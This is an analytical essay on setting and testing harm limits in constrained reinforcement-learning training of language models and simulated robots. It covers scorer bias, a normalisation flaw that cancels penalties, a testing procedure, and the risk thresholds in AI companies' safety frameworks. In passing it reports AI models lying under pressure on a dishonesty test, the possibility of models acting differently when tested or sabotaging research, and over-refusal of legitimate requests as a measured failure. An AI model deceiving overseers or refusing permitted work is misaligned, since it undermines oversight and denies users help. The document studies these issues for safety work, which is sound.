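The experiment by Li and colleagues gives rougher estimates of how much reward robots lose under a stricter limit. On the button task, cutting the limit from 40 to 20 reduced the reward by about 3.5% of its original value for each collision removed from the allowance. On one of the speed tasks, raising the limit from 5 to 20 increased the reward by only 0.6%, less than the usual variation between runs, while violations rose from about 5 to 20 per run. A developer who knew this would have no reason to allow 20, even if the rules permitted it.

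### Four ways to choose

A developer can start from an external requirement, such as a law, a contract or the company's own risk tolerance, and work back to a training limit. Deriving a rate from real-world risk is hard, but this is the only one of the four procedures in which the limit does not depend on how safe the model is or how much the developer would lose by making it safer.

A limit can fail in two ways. The model may be unable to meet it, as with −5 in the table above. Or the model may meet the limit according to the learned cost model but exceed it in true cost, because the cost model is biased. When Li and colleagues adapted Safe RLHF's way of learning costs to their goal-reaching task, the policy satisfied its learned constraint, but its true cost averaged 27 against a limit of 20. They tried stricter training limits of 18, 15 and 10 to compensate. The true cost fell, but the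 balance between reward and safety was worse than with a better cost model. A developer can work out how much margin to leave in a simulator, where the true cost is visible, but mostly has to guess when working with human labels.

The second procedure sets the limit at or below the current model's rate. LARA sets its limits this way, and Safe RLHF may have done the same when it moved its limit to −3. Such a limit will be within reach and have some effect, but it carries over whatever was wrong with the starting point. A rule that halves the harm rate takes one model from 40% to 20% and another from 4% to 2%, and both developers can report the same success. I would trust this procedure for planning the next round of training, but not for deciding when to stop.

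Instead of fixing the harm rate, a developer can fix the price they are willing to pay. Resilient constrained learning, which Hounie and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by letting the training program loosen the limit for a charge. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses it for limits on forecasting errors and explains why it helps. If the limits are too strict, no model may satisfy them all, and the effect of moving any one of them depends on the model, the data and the training algorithm in ways that are hard to know beforehand. The program therefore chooses the loosening $u$ during training:

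$$\max_{u\ge 0}\ V(d+u)-h(u)$$

Here $h(u)$ is the charge for loosening the limit by $u$, and the developer sets it. The program loosens the limit until the reward from a little more slack equals the extra charge, so that $V'(d+u)=h'(u)$. A common choice is the quadratic charge $h(u)=\tfrac{\beta}{2}u^2$. As *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives, the loosening is then simply the multiplier divided by $\beta$:

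$$u^*=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

In the toy case, suppose the developer starts with a 2% limit and sets $\beta$ to 125. The limit loosens by 2.5/125, or two percentage points, and ends up at 4%, where the price is 2.5. With $\beta$ at 1,000, it ends up at about 2.3%. In both cases the developer has chosen the final limit, but only indirectly, by setting $\beta$, which few people outside the training team could interpret.

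This method has a worse problem when the limits concern harm. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which applies constraints to the fine-tuning of language models, notes that a quadratic penalty on loosening the constraints allows the most loosening where they are hardest to enforce. That is sensible for forecasting errors, but it gives the most slack to the kinds of harmful response that are hardest to train away, however serious they are. A developer could set a much higher $\beta$ for severe harms, but would then have to decide how severe each harm is, which is most of the work the method seemed to avoid.

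A developer can also limit the penalty instead of the violation rate without noticing. Many training programs cap the multiplier to keep training stable, and *Everywhere Learning* (2026) proves that this amounts to relaxing some of the constraints. In the toy case, with a cap of 2.5, the penalty never gets strong enough to push the rate below 4%, even if the developer sets the limit at 1%. Han's cap of 10 didn't affect the limit, because the multiplier peaked at about 2. Anyone reviewing a training run should check whether the multiplier reached its cap, since the stated limit was probably not the real one if it did.

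The last procedure is to train models at several limits, plot usefulness against harm, and let whoever is responsible pick a point. This shows the tradeoff before anyone commits to a limit. It also takes a lot of compute, because each point requires at least one full training run and usually several. On the button task, the algorithm with access to true costs averaged 38 cost points, with a spread of about 5 across five runs. With that much noise, a developer could learn very little from comparing single runs at limits of 38 and 40.

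Resampling, as in LARA, can preview the effect of a limit with little compute. Once the responses are generated and scored, re-estimating the multiplier 10,000 times takes about two minutes. The preview covers only the responses the existing model produces in 20 attempts, and training might reach limits that resampling can't. A result of "no solution" at −5 therefore suggests that training may not meet that limit, but doesn't prove it.

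People who look at such a curve tend to choose the bend, after which further safety suddenly requires a much larger sacrifice. Some curves have no bend. In the toy case, the sacrifice required for each further reduction in harm rises smoothly all the way down to zero harm. Where a bend does exist, it shows where further safety becomes inconvenient for the developer, which may be far from where the remaining harm becomes acceptable to the people exposed to it.

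I think the first and last procedures work best together. An external requirement should set the loosest limit allowed. A curve, even a rough one, then shows whether the model can meet that limit and how much performance it would lose under a tighter one. If the loss is very small, as on the speed task, the developer should tighten the limit. If the model can't meet the requirement, the developer can retrain it, add other safeguards or restrict who uses it before anyone considers changing the requirement.

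### Why a fixed penalty does not avoid the choice

Some developers skip the limit and choose a fixed penalty weight. Dai and colleagues write that the approach behind Meta's Llama 2 (2023) requires people to adjust the weights between reward and cost by hand. They compared seven fixed weights, using GPT-4 as the judge, but tested none between 2 and 5, so an untested weight might have done as well as the moving multiplier. Finding it would have taken more training runs, and the developers would still have needed some idea of what result they wanted.

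In the toy case, a model trained with a fixed weight $\lambda$ maximises $\sqrt{\varepsilon}-\lambda\varepsilon$ and settles at this harm rate:

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{4\lambda^2}$$

A weight of 2.5 gives a harm rate of 4% and a weight of 5 gives 1%, so a developer who knows the curve can set the harm rate by choosing the weight. Developers usually don't know the curve. If harmful help earns twice as much reward as expected, the curve is $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and a weight of 2.5 gives a harm rate of 16%, four times the intended rate. With a 4% limit, the rate would have stayed at 4%, and the weight needed to keep it there would have risen to 5.

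A developer can therefore either set a fixed penalty for harm and let the amount of harm vary, or limit the amount and adjust the penalty to meet that limit. A fixed penalty is reasonable for mild harms if the developer can say accurately how much reward each one should cancel out. For anything serious, there is a stronger case for a limit, because misjudging how much harm will occur under a given penalty is more dangerous than losing some usefulness.

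Pandit and colleagues combine the two. Their penalty has a fixed weight but applies only to the part of the average cost that exceeds a limit:

$$\max_{\theta}\ R(\theta)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ C(\theta)-d\big)$$

If the weight is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, the average cost will provably exceed the limit by at most $\epsilon$. For example, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the developer will tolerate an excess of one percentage point, a weight of 100 is enough. The proof assumes that the average reward is never negative. If rewards can run from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, the weight must be twice as large for the same proof to work.

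That bound is safe but very conservative. The inequality derived earlier shows that any weight above the shadow price is enough, because the penalty for exceeding the limit is then larger than the reward gained. In the toy case, a weight just over 5 enforces a 1% limit exactly, while a weight of 3 lets the rate settle at about 2.8%. But the shadow price depends on the limit and the task, so the developer can't know the smallest sufficient weight without some information about the curve.

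Pandit and colleagues chose the weight by trial rather than with their formula, and they say that the choice is "task-dependent". In one comparison, they tried a weight that varied between 3 and 10, and about half of the responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) remained unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, every response fell in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. So they had to choose a weight as well as a limit, and they chose the weight by looking at the resulting mix of safety and helpfulness, much as a developer using an ordinary fixed penalty would.

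## Testing how closely behaviour follows the limit

Once a developer has chosen a limit, someone has to check whether the trained model stays within it. The violation rate in the training log isn't enough, because it comes from the scorer that trained the model and covers only the training prompts. Han ran a fuller check by training one model at limits of 20%, 10% and 5% and having a different model judge its responses to new prompts. Harm was lower at tighter limits, but the measured rates did not match the limits. Han also found two faults that can stop the limit from having any effect on the model's behaviour.

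### One model at three limits

The model was Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, and its harmful training prompts came from MM-SafetyBench, a public set of harmful requests paired with images. Before training, Han had the model answer each candidate prompt four times and kept the prompt only if some answers were harmful and others weren't, because the training method works by comparing answers to the same prompt. Each run lasted 80 steps. The scorer in this experiment was Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that answers predefined questions with probabilities.

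The test used 1,037 harmful prompts from four benchmarks, including requests written inside a picture, and 100 legitimate requests that look risky. Qwen3.8-Max, which never supplied a reward, judged the text of each response. A second judge also saw the images. One person labelled 200 responses without seeing either judge's labels, and Han used the person's labels to estimate what that person would have found across the whole test.

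| Harm limit | Scorer's average at end of training | Harm, text judge | Harm, image-reading judge | Harm, estimated from human labels | Over-refusal, text judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 12.2% | 21.0% | 13.4% | 4% |
| 20% | 15% | 12.0% | 19.7% | 12.9% | 2% |
| 10% | 12% | 7.6% | 15.0% | 9.1% | 3% |
| 5% | 9% | 6.5% | 13.7% | 8.2% | 3% |

Every judge found less harm at the tighter limits, and the model neither refused more legitimate requests nor scored lower on a general test of image understanding. But with the 20% limit, the multiplier rose to about 1, returned to zero by step 53 and stayed there, and the finished model was about as harmful as one trained with no limit.

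The violation rate did not match the 5% limit on either the training prompts or new ones. When the run stopped, the scorer's average was 9% and the multiplier was still rising. Han reports that the multiplier settled in a run of 120 steps. A developer who stopped at 80 steps and told a regulator that the model had a 5% limit would have correctly reported the training setting but misdescribed how the model behaved.

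The text judge's 7.6% is below the 10% limit, but this overstates how well the limit worked, because part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. The test prompts were easier than the training prompts, which Han had picked because the model sometimes got them wrong. Without any limit, the scorer's average was 23% on the training prompts, while the text judge's figure was 12.2% on the test prompts.

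The measured rate also depends on the judge. The image-reading judge gave the same model a rate of 15.0%, well over the limit. That is probably too high, because the human annotator agreed with only 54% of that judge's harmful labels, compared with 81% of the text judge's. The text judge missed 28% of the responses that the annotator called harmful, so its 7.6% is probably too low. The estimate from human labels is 9.1%, but it relies on one person's judgement of 200 responses.

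A more serious weakness is that each row of the table comes from a single training run. Training involves random choices, and a number called the seed fixes them. Han repeated the 10% run with three seeds and compared each run with one that had the same seed but no limit. Harm fell from 12.2% to 7.6% in the first pair and from 10.8% to 5.1% in the second, but only from 10.0% to 9.8% in the third. In the third run with the limit, the scorer had found less harm early in training, so the multiplier had grown less.

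Harm ranged from 5.1% to 9.8% with the same limit. In the table, harm differs by only 1.1 points between the 10% and 5% limits, which is too little to show that the tighter limit made the model safer. The evidence that a 10% limit is better than no limit is stronger, because harm fell by an average of 3.5 points over the three seeds.

### When the scorer's average is wrong

Constrained training uses a scorer to rank the answers to each prompt, so that the model learns which is worse, and uses the scorer's average to check whether the model is over the limit. Developers usually evaluate scorers on ranking, but a scorer can rank perfectly and still have an average that is far too high or too low.

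Han's Proposition 1 works out what happens then. Let $h$ be the true violation rate, $\varepsilon$ the limit and $b$ the scorer's bias, meaning its average minus the true rate. The program compares $h+b$ with the limit, so the multiplier can settle between zero and its cap only when:

$$h+b=\varepsilon,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad h=\varepsilon-b$$

Training therefore steers toward $\varepsilon-b$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Jev underestimated harm on the training responses by about 3 points, so training with a 10% limit steered toward about 13%. If $\varepsilon-b$ is below any rate the model can reach, the multiplier rises to its cap, which then determines the model's behaviour. If $\varepsilon-b$ is above the model's starting rate, the multiplier drops to zero and the limit has no effect.

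The bias was much worse with a second scorer, which Han built by reading answer probabilities from a small open model. On legitimate requests, its average probability of refusal was 18%, compared with 2% from the judge's labels, a bias of +0.16. With a 10% limit on refusals, the target became −6%, which no model can meet. The scorer's average exceeded the limit by 0.08, so with a step size of 0.5 the refusal multiplier should rise by 0.04 at each step, or 3.2 over 80 steps. The recorded value was 2.8. At 0.04 per step, the multiplier would have reached its cap of 10 after about 250 steps.

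The program was penalising refusals in a model that hardly ever refused a legitimate request, and this worked against the limit on harm. The fault would be hard to spot from the settings, since both limits were 10% and looked reasonable.

To check that the average was responsible, Han distorted Jev's probabilities without changing their order. Raising each probability to the power 0.3 turns 0.3 into 0.70, and cubing each one turns 0.3 into 0.03. With the inflated scores, both multipliers hit the cap of 10 in all three seeds. With the cubed scores, the program measured the model as within its limit almost from the start, the harm multiplier returned to zero, and harm stayed at about 12%, as if there were no limit.

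The inflated runs ended with 7.1% harm, slightly better than the 7.5% with Jev's original scores. The multiplier was at the cap, which showed that the 10% limit wasn't working, but a reviewer who looked only at the final harm rate would have concluded that it was.

Correcting the bias takes little labelling. Han had the judge label a few hundred responses from a training run without limits, then fitted a correction that converts the scorer's probabilities to realistic levels without reversing their order. About 200 labels per question reduced the open scorer's bias to about 0.01. The correction applies only to the penalty and to the average that the program compares with the limit. The basic reward keeps the raw scores because the correction gives many slightly different answers the same value, which removes comparisons the model learns from. In a test with Jev, applying the correction to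 the reward as well raised harm from 5.7% to 7.0%.

Adjusting the limits by hand worked less well than correcting the scorer. Han raised the refusal limit to 26%, which exactly cancels the bias of 0.16, and got 9.5% harm in a single run, compared with 7.1% after correcting the scorer. Dropping the refusal limit gave 9.0%. Both fixes also require the developer to know which limit has the problem, and a developer who has collected labels to find that out could use them to correct the scorer instead.

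The same judge supplied the labels for the correction and graded the final test, so the corrected model might suit that judge's biases. Two checks answer most of this objection. Han fitted another correction to labels from a Llama model and got 6.6% harm over three seeds, against 6.1% with the original judge's labels. The human labels also favoured the corrected model.

### When normalisation cancels the penalty

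The second fault is in the training method. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is widely used to train language models, has the model write several answers to a prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer.

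For a harmful prompt, the basic reward is $1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the scored probability that answer $i$ gives harmful help. Adding the penalty gives:

$$r_i=1-(1+\lambda)\,p_i,\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r)}=-\frac{(1+\lambda)(p_i-\bar p)}{(1+\lambda)\operatorname{std}(p)}=-\frac{p_i-\bar p}{\operatorname{std}(p)}$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ cancels out of the advantages. Suppose four answers have harm probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Their advantages are about 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60, whether $\lambda$ is 0 or 3. A larger penalty spreads the rewards further apart, but dividing by their standard deviation reverses this. The program keeps raising the multiplier because harm is over the limit, but this has no effect on the model's training.

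The cancellation is exact when the penalty and the reward use the same score. Han's experiment used the corrected score for the penalty, but the limit still failed. The multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, the measured rate stayed between 15% and 21%, and the final models were no safer than those trained without a limit.

Han tested two ways around this. One is to skip the division, so that a larger multiplier produces a larger update. The other is to normalise the reward and the penalty separately before combining them with the multiplier. The table gives average harm on new prompts over three seeds, with the open scorer and 10% limits on both harm and refusals.

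| Training method | No limits | Limits, raw scorer | Limits, corrected scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 8.9% | – | 10.2% |
| No division | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Separate normalisation | 8.9% (same as standard GRPO) | 7.6% | 4.8% |

Both repairs are needed, because normalisation can remove the penalty even when the scorer has been corrected, and keeping the penalty achieves little if a biased scorer controls it. Skipping the division lowers harm by 2.8 points compared with standard GRPO, from 8.9% to 6.1%. The drop is larger, from 13.1%, when measured against the unlimited model trained without the division, but leaving out the division had made that model worse. Separate normalisation gains 4.1 points but moves the model about twice as far from its original behaviour.

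Even with both repairs, the model did not follow the limit closely. In one corrected run, the harm rate on the training prompts, based on the judge's labels, was 3.2% over the last 20 steps, far below the 10% allowed. This is probably because the multiplier falls slowly. When harm is 7 points under the limit, the multiplier drops by 0.035 per step, so it would take nearly 60 steps to fall from 2 to zero. Too little harm is a better mistake than too much, but with a stricter refusal limit it could make the model somewhat less useful for no reason.

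Separate normalisation comes from *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026), which showed that when a model has several limits, combining the signals before normalising them also lets a change in one multiplier alter the weight of all the others. In a small simulated grid with lava and a battery that runs down, both limits were 1%. Combining the signals first kept violations near zero and left the allowance unused, while normalising them separately let violations rise toward 1%.

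The repaired method missed its target in the driving experiment, which was a harder test. A three-billion-parameter model had to stay on the drivable part of the road in 99% of cases. On difficult scenes, it did so in 92.8% of cases with separate normalisation and 88.7% without. Even the better version left the drivable area about seven times as often as the limit allowed, although the test scenes were harder than typical training scenes.

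*Faithful GRPO* (2026), which applies constraints to reasoning about images, also normalises each signal separately. It adds that doing this with fixed weights cannot enforce a threshold, because the weights do not rise when the model violates the threshold.

### Other tests on language models

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, used seven- and eight-billion-parameter models and varied the limit in an appendix. Their results changed far more abruptly than Han's. When they loosened the limit from 1.16 to 1.40, the harmlessness score fell from 12.23 to 0.84 and the helpfulness score rose from 1.45 to 8.06. The harmlessness score is the negative of the cost that Safe RLHF's cost model assigns, so the average response went from very safe to close to the threshold for harmful.

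Changing a fixed penalty weight had a gentler effect. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, raising the weight from 1 to 3 increased harmlessness from 5.6 to 13.6 and reduced helpfulness from 3.6 to 2.6. The contrast suggests that a small change in a limit can cause a large change in behaviour, and that a developer who tests only two widely spaced limits could miss where the jump occurs. These scores don't count refusals, so they can't show whether the model suddenly began refusing legitimate requests.

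Han's check on an eight-billion-parameter model shows a different risk, that a limit meant to improve safety can make a model that already meets it slightly more harmful. The model met the 10% limit before training. With the corrected scorer, the limit stayed inactive, as it should, but with the raw scorer, harm rose from 3.7% to 4.7%.

Limits seem easier to follow when a program applies them to a trained model's outputs. *MultiRisk* (2025) withholds a response if any of several risk scores is above its threshold, and finds smooth trade-offs between helpfulness and safety over a wide range of limits. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* repeats its check on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and finds that the calculated multiplier again keeps average cost within the limit. Han's failures arose in changing the model's behaviour through training, which neither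 method has to do.

### Simulated robots and cars

Models trained in simulators miss their limits even though the program can count the actual violations, so a biased scorer can't be the cause.

*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained four simulated robot hands to play the piano with a limit on excess motor power. It tested limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144 per performance with two algorithms, CPO and CUP, using three seeds for each combination. CPO played better at the two looser limits than at the two stricter ones, as expected from the shadow price. With CUP, loosening the limit did not consistently help, and the loosest limit produced the least accurate playing of all.

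In theory, a looser limit can't reduce the best achievable reward, because every policy allowed under the strict limit is still allowed. CUP's result therefore reflects the training process, which doesn't always find the best policy. Both algorithms were still above the strictest limit after five million steps, and these runs can't show whether longer training would have met it or whether it was impossible to meet.

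Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, varied the limit for a simulated racing car, where each step in contact with a barrier adds to the cost. All five runs ended over their limits:

| Limit | Seeds | Final cost | Average cost over last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 33.8 | 42.5 |
| 25 | 3 | 40.7 | 43.8 |
| 35 | 1 | 49.6 | 46.5 |

Final costs rise with the limit, but loosening the limit by 20 points raised average cost by only 4. The comparison is weak, because two of the limits had a single seed and their runs also differed in how often an image model scored the scene. Tetteh and Fleming treat it as descriptive. Still, three other algorithms also exceeded the limit of 25 on average on this track, so the problem wasn't specific to one method.

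None of the cars examined for task progress completed even the first stage of the route. Policies that travelled further tended to hit more barriers, so a low cost could mean that the car had hardly moved. This is the driving equivalent of over-refusal, and it would score well if policies were judged on cost alone.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) had better results with a filter that works while the policy runs. The filter estimates how much cost each possible action will lead to and makes actions less likely if they would exceed what remains of the limit. Across five simulated tasks, average cost stayed within most of the limits tested, and the exceptions were limits near zero. On one task, the filter was so restrictive that it cut reward by 39%. Like the filters for language models, it enforces the limit as the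 system acts, so its success is weak evidence about limits that apply only during training.

### A test procedure

The failures above suggest a procedure for anyone who has to test a trained limit:

1. Check the scorer before training. People or a trusted judge should label a few hundred responses to the training prompts. Comparing the labelled rate with the scorer's average gives the bias. The check needs repeating as training proceeds, because the bias can move. Han's open scorer underestimated harm by 24 points early on but by only 2 over the whole run.

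2. Train without a limit and at three or more limits, with several seeds for each. Han's three runs with Jev at the 10% limit averaged 7.5%, but applying the kind of upper bound that Chittepu and colleagues use for prompts to these seeds gives 11.5% at 95% confidence. Six seeds with the same average and spread would bring it down to about 9.4%. These bounds apply to the training method. A developer releasing one particular model should test that model, and should not pick the best seed using the prompts that will supply the published rate.

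3. Record where each multiplier ends. At zero, the limit had no effect at the end of training. At the cap, the cap set the penalty. If the multiplier is still rising, training stopped too early to test the limit.

4. Use new prompts, including kinds of attack that played no part in training, and publish the unlimited model's rate on the same prompts. Without that second number, a reader can't tell a strict limit from an easy test.

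5. Use a judge that had no role in the rewards, and have people label a random sample without seeing its answers. A test that reuses the training scorer would repeat its mistakes, such as the misjudged responses that Pandit and colleagues found. The report should also say what happened to prompts the judge would not process. In Han's test, the judge provider's content filter blocked 11 or 12 items per model, and counting them either way left the main comparison unchanged.

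6. Measure over-refusal on legitimate requests that look risky. Han found that simply instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests cut harm to 5.0%, about as low as the best trained model, but the model then refused 25% of the risky-looking legitimate requests. When Han pooled these with 300 other safe requests, the rate was only 7.3%, which would have passed a 10% limit. The number of requests matters as well, because 3 refusals out of 100 are compatible with a true rate as high as 8.5%.

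7. Report the worst cases beside the average. For a language model, that means the rate for each type of harm and the chance that an attack works if the user tries again. When Han allowed three attempts, correcting the scorer cut the share of attacks that succeeded at least once from 19.2% to 10.3%, so even the better model was slightly over 10% by this measure. For the racing car, one algorithm's average cost of 23.2 met the limit of 25, yet 8.7% of its drives cost more than 100.

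## Writing a risk tolerance into a safety framework

A training program needs a numeric limit, but a company can publish a safety framework without one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all said in some form that they will keep severe risks at an acceptable level. None of their frameworks gives the probability of a catastrophe at which the company would stop. xAI came closest when it set numeric limits on two test results in 2025, but it left both out of the acceptance criteria in its 2026 framework.

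### What five companies call unacceptable

METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines them as protocols for keeping risks "at an acceptable level", and each company decides what that level is. Companies revise their policies often, so the wording quoted below is current only as of the dates given.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" capability if it could widen existing routes to such harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open new ones. OpenAI may release a High model only when safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development. The framework puts numbers on the severity of the harm but not on the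 acceptable chance of it, which depends on what "sufficiently" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

A threshold stated only in words can still lead a company to halt training. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. A security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI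 models, also contributed to these decisions. OpenAI said that it wanted more evidence of alignment before it went ahead, but did not say how much. A month later, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, restated the company's position that it will slow down or stop when the risk is "unacceptable".

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) lists critical capability levels, several of which refer to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so this wording resembles a risk tolerance, but it specifies neither number. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025), the company would stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and the risk could not be mitigated. If a model made the attack much easier but did not uniquely enable it, Meta would place it in a lower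 tier, hold back its release and work on safeguards. The choice of tier therefore depends heavily on how Meta decides what attackers could have done without the model.

| Company and version | Words that set the tolerance | Example of a capability threshold | Test result with a numeric limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become "significantly more likely" | Substituting for scarce experts in novel weapons | None |
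| OpenAI, April 2025 | Risk "sufficiently minimized" | Opening new routes to severe harm | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Severe risk reduced to an acceptable level | Adding expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | No unmitigated risk of uniquely enabling a catastrophe | Significant help with a catastrophic scenario | None |
| xAI, December 2025 | "Risk acceptance criteria" | No formal level | Answer rate below 1 in 20, dishonesty below 1 in 2 |
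| xAI, June 2026 | Risks "determined to be acceptable" | "Risk tiers", not defined in the acceptance criteria | None in the acceptance criteria |

### xAI's two numbers

xAI (2025) put its limits in a framework dated December 30. To be deployed, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It also had to be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a public test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. xAI called both numbers risk acceptance criteria, though neither is a tolerance in the sense of a probability and a severity. The answer rate measures how well a safeguard works, and the dishonesty rate measures a tendency that xAI thinks could make loss of control more likely.

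xAI gave no reason for either number where it set them. It did explain which queries it meant to restrict. With SecureBio, RAND and others, it had identified steps that someone making a weapon would have to complete, such as planning, getting round supply controls, acquiring materials and carrying out laboratory methods. The company used filters to block detailed help with those steps. This is a reasonable account of what to measure, but it doesn't lead to 5% rather than 1% or 10%.

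The risk behind a 5% answer rate can be almost anything. Suppose each query has an independent 5% chance of getting through. Someone who asks 20 questions then has a 64% chance of at least one answer:

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

If a model has an independent 5% chance of answering each restricted question, a person who needs answers to four particular questions and can ask each only once has about a 1 in 160,000 chance of getting all four. Real queries aren't independent, and people can rephrase them. A model might also refuse 95% of the restricted topics every time and explain the remaining 5% to anyone who asks. To estimate risk from the answer rate, xAI would have needed to say which answers matter most and how many attempts an attacker gets.

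The criterion also omits most of the details that a usable limit needs. xAI did not say whether the restricted queries included jailbreaks, or how confident it had to be in the result. If a model answered 6 of 200 restricted queries, the measured rate would be 3%, but the true rate could be nearly 6% at 95% confidence. The query set also contained benign questions, so xAI could have set a limit on over-refusal, but it didn't.

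The MASK limit is harder to defend. A model that lied under pressure in 49% of cases would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a response to an earlier version with the same limit, argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That slightly overstates the point, since developers would have trouble overseeing a model that lies to them. But giving a false answer under pressure from instructions is very different from sabotaging a developer's research, and xAI gave no estimate of how the two are related. xAI itself warned that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

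Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 both stayed under the MASK limit, Grok 4.1 only narrowly. xAI's model card for Grok 4 reports a dishonesty rate of 43%. The November 2025 card for Grok 4.1 reports 49% when the model reasoned before answering and 46% when it didn't. On a test of a thousand questions, chance can move a result near 50% by about three points either way, so a score of 49% doesn't show that the true rate is below the limit. The limit also didn't require xAI to act when the rate rose by six points.

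xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, still refers to the 2025 framework for its assessment of dangerous capabilities. The replacement took effect on June 30. In it, xAI (2026) promises to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, add a safety margin and proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". Neither number appears in the acceptance criteria, and xAI doesn't explain there why it removed them. In December it had said that it planned to add more thresholds.

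Over the same six months, xAI began describing the danger as more serious. In December it cited outside tests showing that its models were worse than a human professional at offensive hacking, and it relied on its basic refusal policy to prevent misuse. By June it said that frontier models could give attackers "meaningful uplift", and it had added filters and monitoring. These stronger safeguards are a sensible response and may well have made Grok safer than the old limits did, but outsiders can no longer compare a published score with a published limit. Under the new criteria, they have to trust xAI's determination.

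### Anthropic's strong argument

Anthropic has a more developed alternative to numerical risk limits. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 8, 2026, sets out what a developer should be able to argue once a model crosses each capability threshold. For the simpler chemical and biological weapons, the policy calls for a "strong argument" that a catastrophe will not become "significantly more likely." That argument has to cover individuals and small teams who use the product or steal the model. At the threshold for automated research, the argument has to cover attackers backed by top-tier states and malicious employees, including the chief executive.

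The evidence has to improve as the danger grows, a requirement that a single pass mark on a benchmark couldn't capture. When sabotage by a misaligned model is merely plausible, the safety argument can be fairly simple and rest on what the model can't do. Once models do much of the research behind the risk assessment, Anthropic calls for "very high evidentiary standards", because the models could have manipulated the evidence.

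Still, "significantly" and "strong" can each mean very different things. Suppose the yearly chance that a small group causes a biological catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 without a certain model and 1.2 in 1,000 with it. The model increases the risk by a fifth, which sounds significant, but that is one additional expected catastrophe every 5,000 years, which a company eager to release the model could call insignificant. Two reviewers could agree on every fact and reach opposite verdicts under the policy. Similarly, an argument that leaves someone 80% convinced might or might not count as "strong".

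Anthropic uses numbers elsewhere in the policy, but they describe the capability, the harm or the comparison, and none limits the probability. It is concerned about novel weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. It imagines them being built by a team that has millions of dollars and would otherwise need to recruit hundreds of specialists. For comparison, it uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which is useful because it stops the comparison from becoming easier as other AI models improve.

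Anthropic's early policy included a sixfold safety buffer between a model's tested ability and the level of concern. The company dropped the buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to say how large it should be. It also stopped naming the deciding tests in advance, because they might miss new risks or signal danger too early. In the current version, Anthropic says it still can't specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It acknowledges that, as a result, developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to judge whether the arguments are adequate.

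The strong-argument standard is also weaker than it first looks, because Anthropic presents it as a recommendation for the whole industry. The company expects to meet it for the simpler weapons threshold and for misalignment, but does not guarantee that it will. It does commit to weighing benefits against risks in a report that it publishes every three to six months.

That is a different kind of rule from a tolerance. A tolerance is a ceiling that stays put however useful the model is. If a company weighs benefits against risks, it will accept a catastrophe with probability $p$ and harm $H$ as long as the benefit $B$ is larger than the expected harm:

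$$B\ge pH,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le \frac{B}{H}$$

A company that weighs risks against benefits would accept up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe if it thought the catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as its model was good. If the next model were twice as beneficial, the company would accept up to 1 in 5,000. There is a decent case for this, since a model that helps to cure diseases may be worth more risk than one that writes advertisements. But the acceptable risk also rises with the developer's opinion of its own product. A fixed ceiling on the risk would limit that rise, and Anthropic's policy has no numerical one.

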